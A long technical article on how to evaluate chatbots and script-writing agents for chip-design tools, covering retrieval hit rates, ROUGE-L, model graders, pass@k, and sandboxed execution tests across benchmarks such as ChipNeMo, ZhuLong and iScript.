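The other question asks for the support DL (distribution list, a mailing list) for build problems with a certain unit. The passage is a fragment of a web page with headings on setting up and building. One line gives the name "Arch-Build-Hotseat", the unit's name, and a note that this is "hotseat support" for build issues. The passage counts as a hit because "Arch-Build-Hotseat" is the right answer. But the passage doesn't identify it as a mailing list, which leaves the answer uncertain for a model that can't interpret "DL". A tester could mark each passage as a full answer, a partial answer or merely related, and report the hit rate for full answers separately.

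The facts needed for one answer are often spread over several passages. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chunks to Functional Evidence*, give the example of define_pdn_grid, an OpenROAD command for laying out a chip's power grid. In the documentation, a default setting is in a table, the syntax is in a code block, and a limit on wire direction is in a paragraph elsewhere. A search that finds only the syntax counts as a hit for many questions about the command, but a script based on that result could still break the limit. Qiu and colleagues therefore grouped the pieces about each command so that the search could return them together.

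Some tests count a hit when the search finds the right document, even if it misses the right passage. ORD-MMBench, a public test with written questions and screenshots, works this way, with one target document per question. Qiu and colleagues' system ranked that document first for 70% of the questions and in the top five for 92%. These figures are hard to compare with NVIDIA's hits, since a search can find the right manual but the wrong section.

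### Testing the answer without the search

To check how well a model uses documentation, a tester can give it the passages needed to answer a question. ORD-QA, a public question set built by Pu and colleagues, makes this possible because each of its 90 items lists the sections needed for the answer. Nearly half the items need more than one. Pu and colleagues cut the OpenROAD documentation into 290 sections, had GPT-4 write questions and answers from one or more of them, and corrected the results by hand. They also wrote some realistic user questions.

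Deng, Bai and Ren (2024), in *ChipAlign*, used ORD-QA to test several models twice, once with the correct sections and once with whatever their search returned. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.315 with the correct sections and 0.276 with the search results. The best of NVIDIA's own models, a small one with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.383 and 0.325. The imperfect search accounts for the difference between each model's two scores. Even the scores with the correct sections are low, but ROUGE-L can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones that are worded differently.

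IBM's engineers found a simpler example of a model failing to use information in its prompt. Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2024), in *Ask-EDA*, tested a chatbot for IBM's chip designers with three sets of 100 questions. One set asked what abbreviations stand for, such as RAT (required arrival time, the latest moment at which a signal may reach a point). The system looked up each abbreviation in a dictionary and put the full name into the prompt. This raised the scores a great deal, but neither of the two 13-billion-parameter models got every abbreviation right. Shi and colleagues checked that the correct entry had been in the prompt, so the lookup did not cause the errors. Newer models may well do better, and the test would be easy to repeat.

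The other two sets covered general design questions and commands. Without retrieval, both models scored zero on commands, which is unsurprising because the commands are IBM's own. With retrieval, their scores rose by more than 60 percentage points. The score is the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the reply. Combining a search by meaning with a search for exact words gave the best results, since the exact-word search helps when a question contains a technical term.

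These gains probably overstate how well the chatbot would do in daily use. The 100 general questions came from an internal forum whose questions and answers were also in the document store, so the search only had to find the same question again. The team reworded the one-line summary on each manual page to make command questions such as "What is the Tcl command that can get the pin capacitance?" An engineer who doesn't know the manual's wording might ask how much load a pin adds. To test how the chatbot handles less familiar questions, a company could remove the forum posts behind its test questions from the store, provided that other documents contain the answers, or have engineers rephrase the questions without looking at the documents.

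### What word overlap misses

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. It divides the length of this series by the length of the chatbot's answer (precision) and by the length of the reference answer (recall), then combines the two into one score, usually as F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

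For the question about placing a single pin, the reference answer might be "Use place_pin to place one pin on layer M5", which has nine words if each command counts as one.

| Chatbot's answer | Shared words | ROUGE-L | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use place_pins to place one pin on layer M5 | 8 | 0.89 | no |
| The command is place_pin | 1 | 0.15 | yes |

The wrong answer scores almost six times as high as the right one because the scoring gives the command no more weight than any other word. This weakness is worse for chip documentation than for ordinary prose, because many chip commands and options differ by only a letter or two.

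Long answers also lose points on ROUGE-L. When Pu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the correct sections for ORD-QA, its ROUGE-L score was relatively low because its answers were longer than the reference answers. On UniEval, an automatic scorer they used to judge factual consistency, it ranked second among the models they tested, so the two scores would lead to different choices of model. Deng and colleagues preferred ROUGE-L, which they found more representative than UniEval on the same questions, but they report no human ratings to support this.

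A model grader can recognize a correct answer in different words, but it may also give a high grade to a wrong answer that is well written. Qiu and colleagues wrote 100 questions on 33 OpenROAD documents and scored nine systems with both ROUGE-L and a model grader. The questions were split equally among looking up parameters, finding the right syntax, putting together a procedure, and debugging or checking limits. Their own system came first on both measures, with 0.473 on ROUGE-L and 93.6 out of 100 from the grader. LightRAG had the lowest ROUGE-L score (0.219) but the second-highest grade (92.8). Qiu and colleagues point out that the scores alone aren't enough to explain this. Someone would have to read LightRAG's answers to find out whether they were correct but worded differently or wrong but well written.

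The second possibility is easy to imagine because the grader's scale adds up five marks of up to 20 points each, for correctness, completeness, relevance, professionalism and conciseness. An answer with the wrong command could get nothing for correctness and still collect up to 80 points. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, had also written the answers for eight of the nine systems. For a chatbot that engineers rely on for commands, a better rule is to give no credit if the command is wrong, and to mark style separately if it matters.

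### Declining to answer

An expert in the panel paper by Xu and colleagues calls invented answers a critical barrier to using language models in industry. A common precaution is to tell the chatbot to answer only from the passages it receives and to decline if they aren't enough. This works only if the model follows instructions, and training on chip text may weaken that ability. Deng and colleagues tested ChipNeMo on IFEval, a public set of 541 prompts with instructions that are easy to check, such as listing exactly ten names. ChipNeMo followed every instruction in 27.9% of the prompts, compared with 43.2% for LLaMA2-70B-Chat, which Meta built on the same base model.

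Deng and colleagues tried to repair this with ChipAlign, which blended the parameters of ChipNeMo and LLaMA2-70B-Chat into one model in 43 minutes, without further training. The blended model complied with 54.3% of the IFEval prompts. The team then tested all three models on 39 practical questions from NVIDIA's hardware engineers, covering architecture, builds, job scheduling and verification. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100.

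| Model | Single questions | With follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 57.00 | 30.25 |
| ChipNeMo-70B | 66.75 | 54.50 |
| ChipAlign-70B | 74.25 | 62.75 |

All three models did worse overall when engineers asked follow-up questions. ChipNeMo's verification score fell from 87.50 to 33.25. The test had 39 questions in four groups, so a few bad conversations could account for much of that drop. But since all three overall scores fell, testing only single questions probably overstates how well the models perform.

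One printed example shows that this scoring can give partial credit to unsupported answers. An engineer asks how to build a particular target with an internal tool. The prompt contains the relevant passages and a sentence for the model to use if they don't provide enough information. The correct option is "-build". LLaMA2-70B-Chat suggested "-target" and received 25 points, and ChipNeMo suggested "--only" and received 50. Deng and colleagues labelled both answers as unsupported by the passages. Declining with the prepared sentence would also have been wrong, since the passages contained the answer, but it wouldn't have given the engineer an unsuitable command to try. The average score doesn't show how often models give unsupported answers, but a separate count would.

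Some published question sets contain unanswerable questions by accident. *EDA Corpus* (2024) combined questions from OpenROAD users' GitHub reports and discussions, answered by experts on the tool, with questions written from the documentation. Pu and colleagues searched the documentation for the passages behind 196 of these questions. A single passage was enough for 164. For the other 32, about one in six, they found no relevant passage, because the question concerned general chip knowledge, came from a discussion outside the scope of the documentation, or referred to an outdated API.

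These 32 questions could have tested whether a chatbot declines to answer, but the scoring didn't allow for it. GPT-4 marked each answer as true, partially true or false, and "false" covered both false information and a failure to answer, so a chatbot that honestly declined would get the same mark as one that invented a command. A company that chooses its chatbot by such a score favours models that guess, because a guess has some chance of a better mark than a refusal. Marking invented commands lower than honest refusals removes the incentive to guess.

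A company can make unanswerable questions from its existing test with little work. It takes questions that the chatbot answers well, removes the passages with the answers from the document store, and asks again. The test is realistic because the related passages stay in place, so the model still receives text that looks relevant. The tester has to remove every copy of the answer, including those in forum posts and old versions of the page.

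With a domain-adapted model, the company must also decide how to score correct answers from memory. ChipNeMo got good ratings without any documents, so it would probably answer some of these questions correctly with the passages removed. If the rule is to answer only from the passages, such an answer counts as a failure to decline. A more lenient rule would accept it if the chatbot makes clear that it has no source. Either rule is workable, but the testers should choose one before they start scoring.

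### Outdated documents

Shi and colleagues mention that large organizations often have redundant versions of the same document in several places. A search by meaning can hardly tell two versions apart, because they differ only in the option that changed. The chatbot may then quote the old version faithfully, and it will still score well on every measure that compares the answer with the fetched passages.

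To test for this, a company can pick some commands whose options changed between two releases, keep both versions of the page in the store, and ask about the changed options. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the release the engineer uses. Some questions should name the release and others should omit it, as engineers often do. When the release matters and the question doesn't mention it, a good chatbot asks which one the engineer uses or gives the answer for each.

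The reference answers also go out of date. An expert's answer from an old GitHub discussion may name a command that no longer exists, and a chatbot that correctly follows the current manual would then lose points. Somebody has to recheck the answers after each major release of a tool. Pu and colleagues' record of which passage supports which question makes this easier, because it identifies the answers that may be affected when a passage changes.

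Wrong answers can also reveal gaps in the documents. Xu and colleagues recommend that companies continually evaluate their chatbots and improve the documents behind them, particularly for common questions. If ten engineers ask which mailing list handles build problems and the search keeps returning an obscure fragment, someone can write a clear page. The team then needs new test questions, because a page written to answer a test question will raise the score on that question without showing that the chatbot answers other questions better.

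## Testing scripts by running them

A tester can run a script, which is a great advantage over judging an answer by reading it. If an engineer wants the number of flip-flops in a rectangle of the layout, the tester can run the script in the tool and check the number, whichever commands the script uses.

### What a running test needs

A running test needs a request, a design in a known state, a licensed copy of the tool and a check on the result. The tests that Liu, Hou and colleagues wrote for ZhuLong, Changxin's script-writing agent, work roughly like this:

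1. The model receives a request in English and a function signature, which fixes the name and inputs of the function it must write. The test program can then call every model's function in the same way.
2. A program prepares the design. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting*, a later Changxin project, it empties the working directories and resets the library files before each run. Without this step, a script could pass because an earlier one had already made the change.
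3. The tool executes the script in a sandbox, with a time limit.
4. Test code checks a list of assertions, which are statements that must be true of the result. The script passes if it runs without errors and every assertion holds.

The sandbox also has to protect everything outside it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built one that stopped generated programs from altering the host computer or sending data out. For their November tests in *Run, Read Back, Refine*, Liu and colleagues confined each agent to a fresh directory and a short list of permitted tools, which also kept the agent away from the test code.

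Running every task takes a lot of tool time. The agent in those tests needed about 550 seconds per task, so running all 449 in sequence would take nearly 69 hours, and the five repeats would take about two weeks. Several sandboxes can run in parallel if the company has enough licences.

### What to compare

A tester can compare the text of the model's script with a reference script, compare what the two scripts print, or inspect the design after the model's script runs. Suppose an engineer asks for a script that deletes the text labels on layer M5 and prints how many it deleted. The test design has 12 such labels.

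| Script | Text close to the reference? | Prints 12? | Labels gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the job with different commands | no | yes | yes |
| Counts the labels but doesn't delete them | yes | yes | no |
| Deletes the labels and also the wires on M5 | yes | yes | yes |

Only the first script is correct, and a text comparison would reject it. Chen and colleagues found that text similarity scores for right and wrong programs overlapped considerably, and Lu and colleagues warn that a near-perfect match doesn't guarantee that a script will run. The third script passes even when the design is inspected, unless another assertion checks that the wires are still there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Run, Read Back, Refine* and add that a pass doesn't show that the layout matches its schematic or obeys the manufacturing rules.

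Comparing printed output works well for scripts that only look something up, but a wrong script can still print the right number by luck. For example, a script meant to count the flip-flops in a rectangle may count all the cells instead, and its answer will be right if the rectangle contains only flip-flops. Running each script on several designs makes this less likely. *Rule2DRC*, a public test of scripts that check layouts against manufacturing rules, has 13,921 layouts for 1,000 tasks, or about 14 per task.

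### How to read pass@k

A language model may write a different script each time it receives the same request, which is why testers report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. With only k attempts per task, the result varies a lot from one test to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the c attempts that pass, and calculate for each task

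$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of groups of k attempts that can be picked from all n, and the numerator is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a randomly picked group contains no success. The tester averages the result over all tasks.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 pass. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them include only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, while pass@1 is 30%. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 83%, is a biased estimate.

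The attempts must also be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a misuse of the formula in which n is the number of test cases for a single script. A script that satisfies three of ten assertions counts as one failed attempt, not three successes.

ChipNeMo's best score on easy Python tasks was a pass@5 of 77%. If every task had the same chance p of success at each attempt, then

$$1 - (1-p)^5 = 0.77, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.25$$

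At the other extreme, the model might always solve 77% of the tasks and never solve the rest, which gives an average success rate of 77% per attempt. Every other pattern gives an average between these two. An engineer who asks for one script might therefore get a working one three times in four or one time in four, and the pass@5 score can't distinguish these cases.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting someone who already knows the tests pick the best of k attempts, but an engineer who needs a new script has no such tests. Chen and colleagues found that one model solved 37.7% of public Python exercises with a single attempt. It solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose from 100 attempts, but 44.5% when they chose the attempt with the highest confidence, measured by the probabilities the model gave its own words. An engineer can ask the model again when a script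 crashes, but has no reason to ask again when a script prints the wrong number without an error.

### ChipNeMo's script tests

Liu, Ene and colleagues tested ChipNeMo on scripts for NVIDIA's own Python library and for a commercial timing tool that takes Tcl commands. For easy and medium tasks, a program compared a reference with either the script itself or the output from running it. The scores combine these two methods, so some correct scripts may have failed because they were worded differently from the reference. For the hard tasks, which involve several API calls, engineers rated a single script from 0 to 10.

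The table gives pass@5 for the easy and medium tasks and the average rating for the hard ones, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Tasks | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B-Chat | ChipNeMo-70B-Steerᴳ | ChipNeMo-70B-SFT | ChipNeMo-70B-Steer | ChipNeMo-70B-Steer with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python easy (146) | 0% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 49% | 77% |
| Python medium (28) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 29% | 32% | 36% |
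| Python hard (25) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Tcl easy (708) | 20% | 7% | 29% | 27% | 45% | 84% |
| Tcl medium (27) | 52% | 4% | 52% | 74% | 56% | 85% |
| Tcl hard (25) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

GPT-4 scored 0% on the Python tool, even with five attempts per task, because it lacked knowledge of the functions in NVIDIA's library. It did better than ChipNeMo at general programming, solving 67% of the public Python exercises from Chen and colleagues' paper, compared with 30.5% for ChipNeMo. The team tried retrieval for scripts only with ChipNeMo, so the table doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done with the library's documentation, which a company needs to know when it decides whether to train its own model.

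The experts' chip examples raised the average of the four automatic scores by about 18 points, although they had lowered the SteerLM chatbot's ratings. The paper's summary reports more than 70% correctness on simple scripts, but only the two scores with retrieval are that high, and both allow five attempts.

The ratings for hard tasks are difficult to interpret as a measure of usefulness, because a script with one wrong argument might earn 8 out of 10 and still not run. NVIDIA's interface for requesting and running scripts let engineers see how many corrections each script needed, and that number would be a more practical score.

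*Assessing Economic Viability* (Sharma, Ene and colleagues, 2024) reports a later NVIDIA test in which engineers rated Tcl scripts for a timing tool, again from 0 to 10. The test used more than 25 medium and more than 25 hard tasks, and the reported accuracy was 79% for ChipNeMo, 70% for GPT-4 Turbo and 68% for Anthropic's Claude 3. In the earlier test, GPT-4 had earned 1.1 out of 10 on hard Tcl tasks. The newer model is unlikely to explain the whole jump. The later test included medium tasks, and one of its published requests names the command to use and describes the loop. Either the tasks were easier or the engineers marked more generously, so the two sets of ratings are not comparable.

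### Why retrieval lowered the hard scores

Retrieval raised ChipNeMo's scores on easy tasks from 49% to 77% for the Python tool and from 45% to 84% for the Tcl tool. On hard tasks, its ratings fell from 3.6 to 2.3 for the Python tool and from 2.9 to 0.8 for the Tcl tool. Liu, Ene and colleagues explain that retrieval supplied the names and descriptions of related APIs, which are most of what the easy tasks require. They take the drop on hard tasks as a sign that existing retrieval methods suit ordinary language better than code, and conclude that training matters more where good examples are scarce.

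This is plausible, but the team didn't test it. The hard tasks were also scored differently, with one attempt instead of five and an engineer's rating instead of an automatic check, and there were only 25 of them per tool. The search may also have returned the wrong APIs, since a request that involves many parts of a design seldom names them all. A company could check this by having an expert choose the right API pages for each hard task. If the ratings recovered, the problem would be the search, but if they stayed low, it would be the model's failure to use the pages it was given.

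The missing code examples may be part of the explanation. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested retrieval on four less common Python libraries. Removing the code examples from the documentation cut accuracy from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39, according to the summary in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026). That would explain why descriptions alone help little, but not why they do harm.

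*To See is Not to Master* (2026) also supports the emphasis on training. It compares models that retrieve examples of a library's use with models trained on the library. Retrieved examples improved all 16 reported measures, and training improved each one further.

### JARVIS

In *JARVIS*, Pasandi, Kunal and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA, several of whom had also worked on ChipNeMo, built a more elaborate system around that model. They first trained ChipNeMo further on 35,000 generated examples for an internal Python tool. The resulting model writes a draft, and an agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 repairs it with the help of several other programs.

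One of these programs compares every call in the script with a map of the tool's objects and their attributes, which the team built from the manual. In one example, the draft tries to read a route length from a node. The checker reports that nodes have no such attribute and gives the shortest path to it, from the node to its pin and then to the net. Another program supplies rules that models tend to miss, such as calculating a cell's power before reading its leakage.

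The checker described by Pasandi and colleagues doesn't run the design tool, although they call its work simulation. Their evaluation didn't depend on running scripts either. For the easy tasks, a program looked for the expected API names in the text. People judged the medium and hard tasks, because the scripts needed design data to run. All results are for a single attempt.

| System | Easy (150 tasks) | Medium (30) | Hard (20) |
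|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| ChipNeMo | 46% | 56% | 36% |
| ChipNeMo with generated examples | 67% | 62% | 43% |
| JARVIS, complete | 92% | 93% | 81% |
| JARVIS without the rules | 89% | 84% | 56% |
| JARVIS without retrieval | 73% | 79% | 80% |

The team reports these figures as pass@1, but the scores for the hard tasks can't be exactly that, because the share of 20 tasks passed would have to be a multiple of 5%. Scores such as 81% and 43% must include partial marks or average several judgments, so 81% doesn't mean that about 16 scripts worked.

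Retrieval now raised the scores on hard tasks by one point instead of lowering them. Pasandi and colleagues had noticed that complete code samples for a different problem misled the model, so they retrieved API entries and single lines of code instead. The rules added 25 points on hard tasks. The team wrote some of them after studying common errors in its experiments and had an agent extract others from questions with reference scripts. A company that copies this method has to keep its test tasks out of both the experiments and the questions, or the rules will contain hints about the answers.

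### ZhuLong

Liu, Hou and colleagues used the commercial tool to run every script written for the 158 PyAether tasks of August 2026. ZhuLong can search the API documentation, read the entry for a function, run code and revise it after seeing the result. In a step the team calls self-exploration, another agent had tried out functions in the sandbox before the test to discover undocumented behaviour, such as whether a parameter accepts an empty list.

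The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 23.6% of the tasks on its own. Adding retrieval raised this to 32.3%, and the complete system reached 78.5%. Liu, Hou and colleagues label these scores Pass@1, but they allowed up to three complete runs per task. With one run, the complete system solved 62.7%, and with two it solved 76.0%. If every task had the same 62.7% chance of being solved in each run, three independent runs would solve about 95%, so the agent evidently kept failing many of the same tasks.

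Liu, Hou and colleagues don't make it entirely clear what triggers another run. They write that the agent continues until it succeeds or decides that further attempts are unlikely to help, but success could mean that the agent's own trial worked or that the script passed the hidden test. With one run, 59 tasks failed, and 38 still failed after two. Restarting every failure would therefore require 158 + 59 + 38 = 255 runs. The team recorded 243, which suggests that the hidden test usually triggered the restart but doesn't prove it. In the later *Self-Evolving* project, the agent did receive the hidden test's result, but only as a pass or fail.

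An engineer with a new request has no hidden test, so if the hidden test triggered the restarts, 62.7% is the better estimate of what the engineer would get. *Run, Read Back, Refine* reports a similar figure, an average of 60.1% on the same 158 tasks with the same language model. Its agent could revise its script but not restart a task.

The *Self-Evolving* project's 92.4%, which comes from a single pass through the tasks, may also include restarts, because the team kept its other settings in line with ZhuLong's. On 40 of the harder tasks, the system averaged 77.5% over five passes with guidance written by an experienced engineer and 80.0% with guidance extracted from its own earlier work.

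### How much running adds

The August and November tests differ greatly in how much letting the agent run its code seemed to matter. The table shows the share of the 158 PyAether tasks solved. The November tests used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and an improved search.

| Configuration | August, up to three runs | November, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23.6% | 14.3% |
| Complete system without running code | 37.3% | 71.1% |
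| Complete system without retrieval | 34.2% | 73.4% |
| Complete system without self-exploration | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Complete system | 78.5% | 82.5% |

In the August results, the agent's score fell by 44 points without retrieval and by 41 when it couldn't run its code. It needed both, though Liu, Hou and colleagues called running the code the main source of improvement. By November, removing either one lowered the score by only about 10 points. Across all 449 tasks on four commercial tools, the model scored 19.7% alone, 68.6% with retrieval and self-exploration, and 76.5% when it could also run its code. A company that can't run a tool while the model writes scripts now loses much less accuracy than the August results suggested, but it still needs to run the finished scripts to find out which ones work.

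The November results also weaken the case for training a specialized model. In 2025, GPT-4o scored almost nothing on NVIDIA's internal tool, even with retrieval. A general 2026 model that could search and read the documentation solved most tasks on commercial tools it could hardly use without that access. But none of the four tools was a private library like NVIDIA's, so a company should repeat the comparison on its own library.

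The feedback an agent gets after a run also affects its score. Liu and colleagues tried three versions in November. With no feedback, the agent solved 68.8% of the 449 tasks. This rose to 71.9% when it was told only whether the run had passed or failed, and to 76.5% with full feedback, which included error messages, printed output, the state of the design and the outcome of each assertion. If those assertions came from the test itself, the agent had help that it wouldn't have with an engineer's new request. The agent also took longer with only a pass or fail than with full feedback, at 682 seconds per task against 550, because it had to guess what was wrong.

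The number of times an agent may run code also affects its score. On the PyAether tasks, an agent that could execute code only once solved 63.8%, and one allowed ten executions solved 77.7%. An agent that couldn't run code at all solved 71.1%, more than the agent with one execution, partly because tight limits left some tasks unfinished. Two teams can therefore report different scores for the same model only because they allowed different numbers of executions.

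The choice of language model still makes a large difference. In August, ZhuLong's score ranged from 55.7% with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 83.5% with Kimi-K2.6. The order changed in November, when GLM-5.3-Flash led on the same tasks with 86.8% and Kimi-K2.6 came fourth with 77.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro by almost 23 points in August but fell nearly four points behind it once restarts were no longer possible. A company should compare models under the conditions in which its engineers will use them.

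Those conditions often include an open design with unsaved changes. Liu, Hou and colleagues tried ZhuLong on 20 such tasks, with one attempt each and no self-exploration. It solved 12 in PyAether and 10 in SKILL, the language of the Cadence tool. They compare the 60% for PyAether with the 78.5% on the main test, but the main test's single-run score of 62.7% is a fairer comparison. On that basis, working in an open session lowered the agent's success rate only slightly, although with 20 tasks a single script changes the score by five points.

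## Grading scripts without the commercial tool

Changxin could run every script because it had the tools. Many researchers can't, though at universities price is seldom the reason. Kahng cites a price of about $3,000 for 300 seats of a vendor's entire range. But universities are also bound by the bans on benchmarking and disclosure, and they have to maintain servers, check users' locations against export rules and report to vendors. Junkin (2022), writing for Cadence in *Supporting the Scientific Method for the Next Generation of Innovators*, made clear that the company's permission for academics to share scripts doesn't override any legal agreement.

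Xu and colleagues point out that checking scripts on a complete design also takes a long time and that no single design suits every request. Another group can repeat a result only if it has the same tool version and design.

Researchers therefore look for substitutes for running the commercial tool. Lu and colleagues ran AutoEDA's scripts in commercial tools but also scored them with CodeBLEU, which measures how similar a script is to a reference. The *ChipLingo* team wrote thousands of short-answer questions, mainly about tool commands, design flows and troubleshooting. Because matching strings was too crude, the team had a model grade the answers, and it cited studies of general chat and text to support that choice. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues went further with iScript by having engineers check the grader on chip scripts.

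### iScript's two checks

iScript is a model with 8 billion parameters that writes Tcl for Innovus, Cadence's layout tool. The 116 tasks in iScript-Bench involve querying a design, checking its nets, and adjusting its floorplan, placement and timing. Each script goes through two checks:

1. The script runs in a small sandbox built around a minimal chip layout. A program searches the log for the tool's error marker and fails the script if it finds one.
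2. A model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives each remaining script with the request, the reference script and manual extracts that define the relevant commands and object properties. It decides whether the script does what the request asked.

The sandbox can catch a misspelt command or an invalid option, but not a script that runs without errors and does the wrong job. It may also fail a correct script that refers to something the minimal layout lacks, such as a second clock.

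The table shows the share of tasks with a valid script (no error in the log) and the share with a correct script (accepted by the grader).

| Model | Valid, one attempt | Correct, one attempt | Valid, five attempts | Correct, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iScript | 59.5% | 19.0% | 91.4% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 14.7% | 73.3% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% | 10.3% | 35.3% | 23.3% |
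| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.2% | 2.6% | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.8% | 2.6% | 26.7% | 9.5% |

The ranking is out of date, because the four general models all came out in 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since, but the gap between valid and correct scripts is still instructive. The sandbox check alone would have given iScript almost twice Gemini's score. With one attempt per task, though, iScript wrote correct scripts for 22 tasks and Gemini for 17. Given five attempts at each of the 21 placement tasks, iScript produced a valid script for all of them but a correct one for only seven.

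The training data may explain this. Xu and colleagues combined commands and parameters from manuals and forums into scripts, discarded those with invalid syntax, and had GPT-4.1 infer a request that each remaining script might fulfill. They did not filter the scripts for functional correctness. Of iScript's valid first attempts, 32% were correct, compared with 47% of Gemini's and 55% of Claude's.

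### How well the grader agreed with engineers

All the figures for correct scripts depend on the grader. To test it, Xu and colleagues gave experienced engineers 100 scripts drawn at random from 784 valid ones.

| | Engineers accepted | Engineers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted | 39 | 0 |
| Grader rejected | 3 | 58 |

The grader's precision, the share of its acceptances that the engineers shared, was 39 out of 39. Its recall, the share of good scripts that it accepted, was 39 out of 42, or 93%. The two sides agreed on 97 scripts, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the engineers accepted 42% at random and the grader 39%, they would agree on 0.42 × 0.39 + 0.58 × 0.61, or about 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the grader covered:

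$$\kappa = \frac{0.97 - 0.518}{1 - 0.518} \approx 0.94$$

This is a very good result. Xu and colleagues conclude that the grader gives a trustworthy lower bound and that the reported pass rates are not inflated, but the sample is too small to guarantee that. A grader with a true precision of 91% would still get 39 acceptances in a row right about one time in forty, so 91% is roughly the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

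Precision also depends on what share of the scripts are correct. The 58 correct rejections are compatible with a grader that accepts up to 6% of wrong scripts. Suppose a grader that accepts 6% receives 1,000 scripts from a weak model, of which 100 are correct. It accepts about 93 of the correct scripts and 54 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 63%. A company whose tasks are harder than iScript-Bench's can't assume that the grader's precision will still be perfect.

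The paper says the engineers reviewed the scripts but doesn't mention running them. Someone reading a script can miss a wrong argument to a correct command, the kind of error Li and colleagues found most often in layout scripts. If the engineers and the grader both missed such an error, it counted as agreement.

Nobody reviewed the scripts that failed in the sandbox. Five models making five attempts at each of 116 tasks would produce 2,900 scripts. If the 784 valid scripts came from that full set, more than 2,100 failed. If one in twenty of those was correct but failed because the minimal layout couldn't handle it, the number of correct scripts would rise by about a third. Running twenty or thirty of the rejected scripts on a fuller design would show whether this is a real problem.

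### Good scripts that differ from the reference

The three good scripts that the grader rejected all used different commands from the reference. The grader had the manual extracts, which should have helped it recognize an alternative, but it evidently still relied too heavily on the reference.

This is a common fault. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, in tests on general questions, grading against references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 correct answers that the references didn't cover, model graders given only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. Graders also given relevant facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. For scripts, the manual extracts supply those facts, and a second or third reference script would help further.

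A wrong reference does more damage. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes language models grading school and textbook physics. GPT-5.2's average error fell from 13.1% of the available marks to 8.3% when it was given the official solution. When the graders were given a deliberately false solution, they gave some correct answers almost no marks. An outdated reference script could likewise lead a grader to mark down correct scripts.

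A grader may also ignore the reference answer and rely on what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) proposes testing for this by replacing the reference answer with a different one and checking whether the verdict changes. The test suits a company whose internal commands resemble public ones, because a grader might judge a script by the public command's options.

### Lenient and strict graders

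Two studies from 2026 tested graders on Verilog, where simulation can show which code is right. Neither gave the graders a reference. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had four models from 2025 judge solutions to public design tasks.

| Grader | Correct designs accepted | Wrong designs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.0% | 29.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.5% | 20.2% | 80.3% |
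| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.9% | 3.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.1% | 1.1% | 88.3% |

The graders with the highest precision got it by rejecting nearly everything. A tester who looked only at precision would choose Qwen 3 Coder, which accepted about one in sixteen correct designs.

The same four models had written the designs, and the testbenches passed between 55.9% and 59.7% of each model's work. But Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 10.5% of Qwen's wrong designs and 47.9% of GPT-OSS's. It accepted about a third of all Qwen's designs and two thirds of all GPT-OSS's. Ranking the models by its judgments would have made GPT-OSS look twice as good as Qwen when they were about equal.

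Newer graders do much better. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 228 small Verilog modules, shown one at a time, half of which were buggy. The best models judged about 97% of the modules correctly. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. They differed mostly in how many correct modules they rejected, from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. These rejections often came from misapplied Verilog rules or requirements that weren't in the specification. Tcl for a commercial tool is probably harder to judge, since models have seen far less of it than of Verilog.

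The wording of the prompt also affects the grades. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in a public Python set when it gave only a verdict, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. Mahmud, by contrast, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86% by asking for reasoning. The order probably accounts for the difference. Jin and Chen's prompt asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to change it, while Mahmud's asked for the reasoning first. When Mahmud requested the same detailed reasoning after the verdict, accuracy didn't improve.

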